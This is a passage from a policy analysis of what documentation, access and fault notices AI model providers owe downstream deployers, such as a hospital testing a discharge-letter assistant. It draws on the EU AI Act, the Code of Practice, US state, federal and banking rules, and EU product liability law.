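Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote to help providers comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item for one or more of three readers: the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), national authorities, and "downstream providers" such as our hospital. Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, while the other two receive theirs only on request and have to state a legal basis and a purpose.

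| Subject | What downstream providers receive | What only authorities can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the provider, the model and its versions; release dates; any earlier model it modifies | Proof of authenticity, such as a hash of the files or the address of the service |
| Size and design | Architecture, types and maximum size of input and output, a range for the number of parameters | The exact number of parameters |
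| Distribution | Ways to get the model, type of licence, a list of any other assets on offer | A link to the licence itself |
| Use | Usage policy, intended or banned uses, suitable kinds of system, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | The main stages, and the reasons for important choices |
| Data | Types, broad sources and methods of preparation | Amount, languages and subject areas; how the provider selected the data; checks for bias |
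| Computing power and energy | Nothing | Training time, computing power and energy used |

*Annex XII* lists the number of parameters among the things a downstream provider should receive, but the form gives the provider only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Having only a range makes no difference to a discharge letter, but some of the other items reserved for authorities do matter to testers.

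The form recommends 200 words for the description of the training data's languages and subject areas. If very little of the data was in Turkish, a hospital with many Turkish-speaking patients would test more of their records. The list of models that generated synthetic training data would help the hospital choose a second model to check the letters. The hospital receives the name of an earlier model only if the new one is a modified version of it.

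The bigger problem is that the form has no field for known failures, test results, default filters, hidden instructions or number format. Article 53 does oblige the provider to record its evaluation results, but in a separate document that it only has to show to the authorities.

A provider could fill in every field marked for downstream providers and still leave the hospital unaware that the model loses details from long records. The law's stated aim is a good understanding of the model's limitations, which the hospital would hardly have. The annex and the form are minimum lists, so the better reading is that a provider must disclose a serious weakness it knows about even if no field covers it. But the hospital can't count on every provider reading the law that way.

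### Asking for more

The hospital can also ask the model provider for information. Signatories to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to publish contact details for such requests and to answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The Act sets no deadline for answering downstream providers.

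For application testers, this is probably the most useful promise in the code. The hospital could write, "Have you found that this model omits facts from inputs longer than 80,000 tokens, and if so, how often?" A signatory that knew the answer would have to give it, unless it could show that the answer was a trade secret.

The promise covers information the hospital needs to understand the model for its own application "and" to comply with the Act. A provider could argue that both conditions must hold, so a hospital with few duties under the Act is entitled to few answers. That reading would defeat much of the promise's purpose, but a hospital that has a specific duty under the Act can reduce the risk by naming it in its request.

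The hospital also has to know what to ask, so it should add a general question about any known tendency to omit or alter facts in summaries. It should send both questions before the assistant goes into use, because in 14 days the hospital would send 4,000 letters, about 400 of them for patients with an allergy.

Signatories to the code also promise to update the documents when a model changes and to keep the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. The old versions could help an investigator find out what the provider had told customers at the time of a patient's death, but signatories do not promise to give hospitals copies of them.

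### Confidentiality and open models

Article 53 lets providers consider their trade secrets when deciding what to share, and it requires whoever receives the documents to keep them confidential. A hospital that plans to hire an outside evaluator should therefore ask for permission to share the documents with the evaluator when it first requests them.

The confidentiality rule covers what the hospital obtains under Article 53. It should not stop the hospital from warning others about a fault its own testers found, although a contract might. The code encourages providers to consider publishing some or all of the documents, which would also help the hospital in Groningen and the academic.

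Providers of some open models are exempt from the documentation duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Apache 2.0 gives those permissions, but a company's own licence with commercial restrictions may not.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The biggest open models may therefore come with more documentation than the smaller ones that a hospital can most easily run itself. For a smaller model, the hospital may have only the model card, and many model cards contain little about failures.

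### Is there a right to access, test items or a frozen version?

Article 53, *Annex XII* and the form do not entitle a deployer to more access than it has bought, to test items, or to a version of the model that stays the same. The closest provision is the form's list of other assets on offer, which can include evaluation code, but a provider that offers none can leave the list empty.

The Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or access to essential services, and for AI in certain regulated products. Its Article 25 covers two situations.

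When a company builds a high-risk system from other companies' parts, it must agree in writing with each supplier on the information, "technical access and other assistance" it needs to comply with the EU AI Act. The July 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of parts covered. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose models.

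In the second case, somebody gives a high-risk purpose to a finished AI system that was not high-risk. The original provider must then provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. These three items, which the amendment spelled out, come closer to what testers need than anything else in the Act. But the duty applies to providers of whole systems, such as a chatbot, and not to companies that supply only the model. The original provider can also avoid it by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

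The first rule is broader but vague. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that a supplier has to meet a request only if the builder needs the information for a specific duty under the Act. At a minimum, the paper says, the supplier should provide whatever the builder needs to comply and cannot reasonably get by itself. The more a part affects the risks of the finished system, the more the builder may ask about it. On this view, a company that supplies the model for a high-risk medical system would owe the builder much more information than one that supplies a web search.

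Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder concerning the high-risk system. Companies further up the chain would pass information down from one to the next. This is practical, but he acknowledges that the Act hardly deals with the earlier links. If Microsoft sold the hospital a service built on an OpenAI model, the hospital could ask Microsoft for information, but what it received would depend on Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

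He also thinks that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and accepted it, or advertised their product for it. Without that exception, one line in the terms would let them avoid the duty. He worries that heavy or uncertain duties would lead suppliers to withdraw from fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. That could happen, but a supplier that stays and answers no questions is hardly better for a hospital than one that withdraws. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind his paper, though the paper says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

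A written agreement under Article 25 could cover a fixed version of the model or a set of test records. The hospital would have to show that it needed these to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, and then negotiate for them. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, and it would be good to include a clause on versions.

### When the high-risk duties start

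None of this helps anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them shortly before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services
- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law

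The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group.

Our letter assistant does not clearly belong in either category. Drafting letters is not among the stand-alone uses, and whether the software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A tool that only rearranges notes for a doctor to check may not count, while one that recommends treatment probably would. The hospital should get legal advice, because whether it will ever have a claim under Article 25 depends on the answer.

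### Enforcement since August 2026

The documentation duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler, the office expected providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code or complied with it in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

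Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

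Neither account mentions the Commission asking whether downstream providers were receiving their documents. It could ask at any time, because Article 91 lets it request all the documentation that Article 53 requires. It must warn the provider of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission reasonably started with model theft after a summer of security incidents, but for now a provider with thin documentation may not feel much pressure to improve it.

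*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for downstream providers to complain that a model provider has not met its duties under Articles 53 to 55. Anyone can use a separate tool to complain about suspected violations within the AI Office's remit, so the hospital in Groningen could report a problem even though it has no right to the documents. If our hospital asked a clear question about omissions and got no useful reply, it should complain, because otherwise the AI Office will have little idea of what testers lack.

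The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, entitles the Commission to access that other testers lack. The Commission can demand API access, the source code, the weights, access to the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for every level of access the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot monitor the evaluation.

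The Commission has these powers to check whether a provider obeys the law and to investigate systemic risks. It will not use them to find out why one hospital's letters omit penicillin. But the powers show that EU lawmakers consider it workable to give outsiders deep access when they are bound to secrecy, which weakens any claim that supervised access after a patient's death would be impossible.

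### The outside evaluators the EU has in mind

The Act and the code also give a role to independent external evaluators who test models with systemic risk. Their findings help to assess dangers that could affect the whole EU. This role does not extend to people who test applications.

The AI Office is working out who should qualify as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system. Evaluators would need to be experts in the relevant danger, skilled in testing for it, and free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

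A clinician who checks discharge letters for her own hospital would not meet these criteria and would have no reason to try. But if she traced an error to the model itself, her evidence could help the official evaluators, who are unlikely to see many discharge letters.

### The United States

The American rules most relevant to testers come from a state law, federal purchasing policy and bank supervision. All three have been revised, so anyone relying on them should check the current text.

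Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or health care. It required developers of these systems to give deployers documents on intended and harmful uses, known limitations, the types of training data, and how they had tested the system's performance and looked for discrimination. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had to tell the state's attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. The legislature later postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to reconsider the law.

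That version required more of what testers need than the EU's form does, including information on limitations and testing. But it would have done little for our hospital, because a letter assistant does not decide who gets care, and omitting an allergy is not discrimination unless it happens more often to some groups of patients than others.

In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which uses purchasing contracts to implement an executive order against ideological bias in the language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies have to obtain a usage policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. The executive order discourages agencies from demanding model weights. A federal hospital could benefit from these requirements, and private hospitals would too if vendors published the same documents. But the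 policy is about truthfulness and political neutrality, so a vendor could satisfy it without testing any medical summaries.

Bank supervisors have dealt with outside models for much longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance telling banks to obtain evidence from vendors on a model's design, intended use, test results and limitations, and to expect vendors to keep monitoring the model and share the results. Joint guidance from 2023 on outside suppliers in general advised banks to negotiate contract terms on issues such as audits and notice of significant changes. Regulators wrote the 2011 guidance with conventional statistical models in mind, so a bank should ask its supervisor how far it applies to language models.

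This guidance applies to banks, so a model provider that refuses breaks no rule. But the bank may then have to limit its use of the model or choose another, so providers that want banks as customers have a good reason to cooperate.

### Liability after a patient is harmed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people injured by a defect claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

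If a letter omits an allergy and the patient is badly hurt by penicillin, she could sue the maker of the assistant. That may be the hospital itself, since the directive covers organisations that develop a product for their own use. She could also sue the maker of a defective component that caused the harm. A foundation model built into the assistant could well count as a component, though courts have not yet settled this.

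The model's provider would have a defence if the fault lay in the design of the assistant, for example if the software never passed the nursing notes to the model. If the model had received the allergy information but left it out of the letter, the patient would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. That could be difficult if the model makes such a mistake once in 1,000 letters, particularly if the provider had warned customers to check for it.

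The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient suing it has presented a plausible case. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

An injured patient might therefore obtain the provider's test results on long records, even though the hospital's testers had no right to see them before she was hurt. This order is backwards, because seeing the results earlier could have prevented the injury. The directive may still help testers indirectly, because it gives providers a financial reason to send warnings that no law specifically requires. A company cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, and a clear warning to deployers is likely to help it in court.

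The table sets the six things a provider could supply against each of these rules. The Colorado column describes the 2024 law as passed, and the bank column describes what supervisors tell banks to seek.

| What a provider could supply | EU AI Act now, with the code | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Colorado | US federal purchasing | US bank guidance | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
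| Access | Nothing beyond what the customer buys | Necessary technical access, by written agreement | Nothing | Nothing beyond the purchase | Whatever the bank negotiates | Nothing |
| A stable version | Nothing, but signatories update documents after changes | Only if the agreement includes it | Nothing | Nothing | Notice of significant changes, by contract | Nothing |
| Documentation | The *Annex XII* minimum; signatories answer further questions within 14 days | Whatever the builder needs to comply | Uses, limitations, data and testing | Usage policy, card and user guidance | Design, test results and limitations | Relevant evidence after harm, by court order |
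| Test materials and tools | A list of any on offer | Only if the agreement includes them | Nothing | Nothing | Results, but not the tests themselves | Possibly, as evidence in court |
| Permission to test | Nothing | Access for testing when a system becomes high-risk | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the bank negotiates | Nothing |
| Notice of faults | A general duty to explain limitations | Known failure modes when a system becomes high-risk | Probable discrimination, within 90 days | A way for users to report bad outputs | Results of the vendor's monitoring | No specific duty, but a reason to warn |
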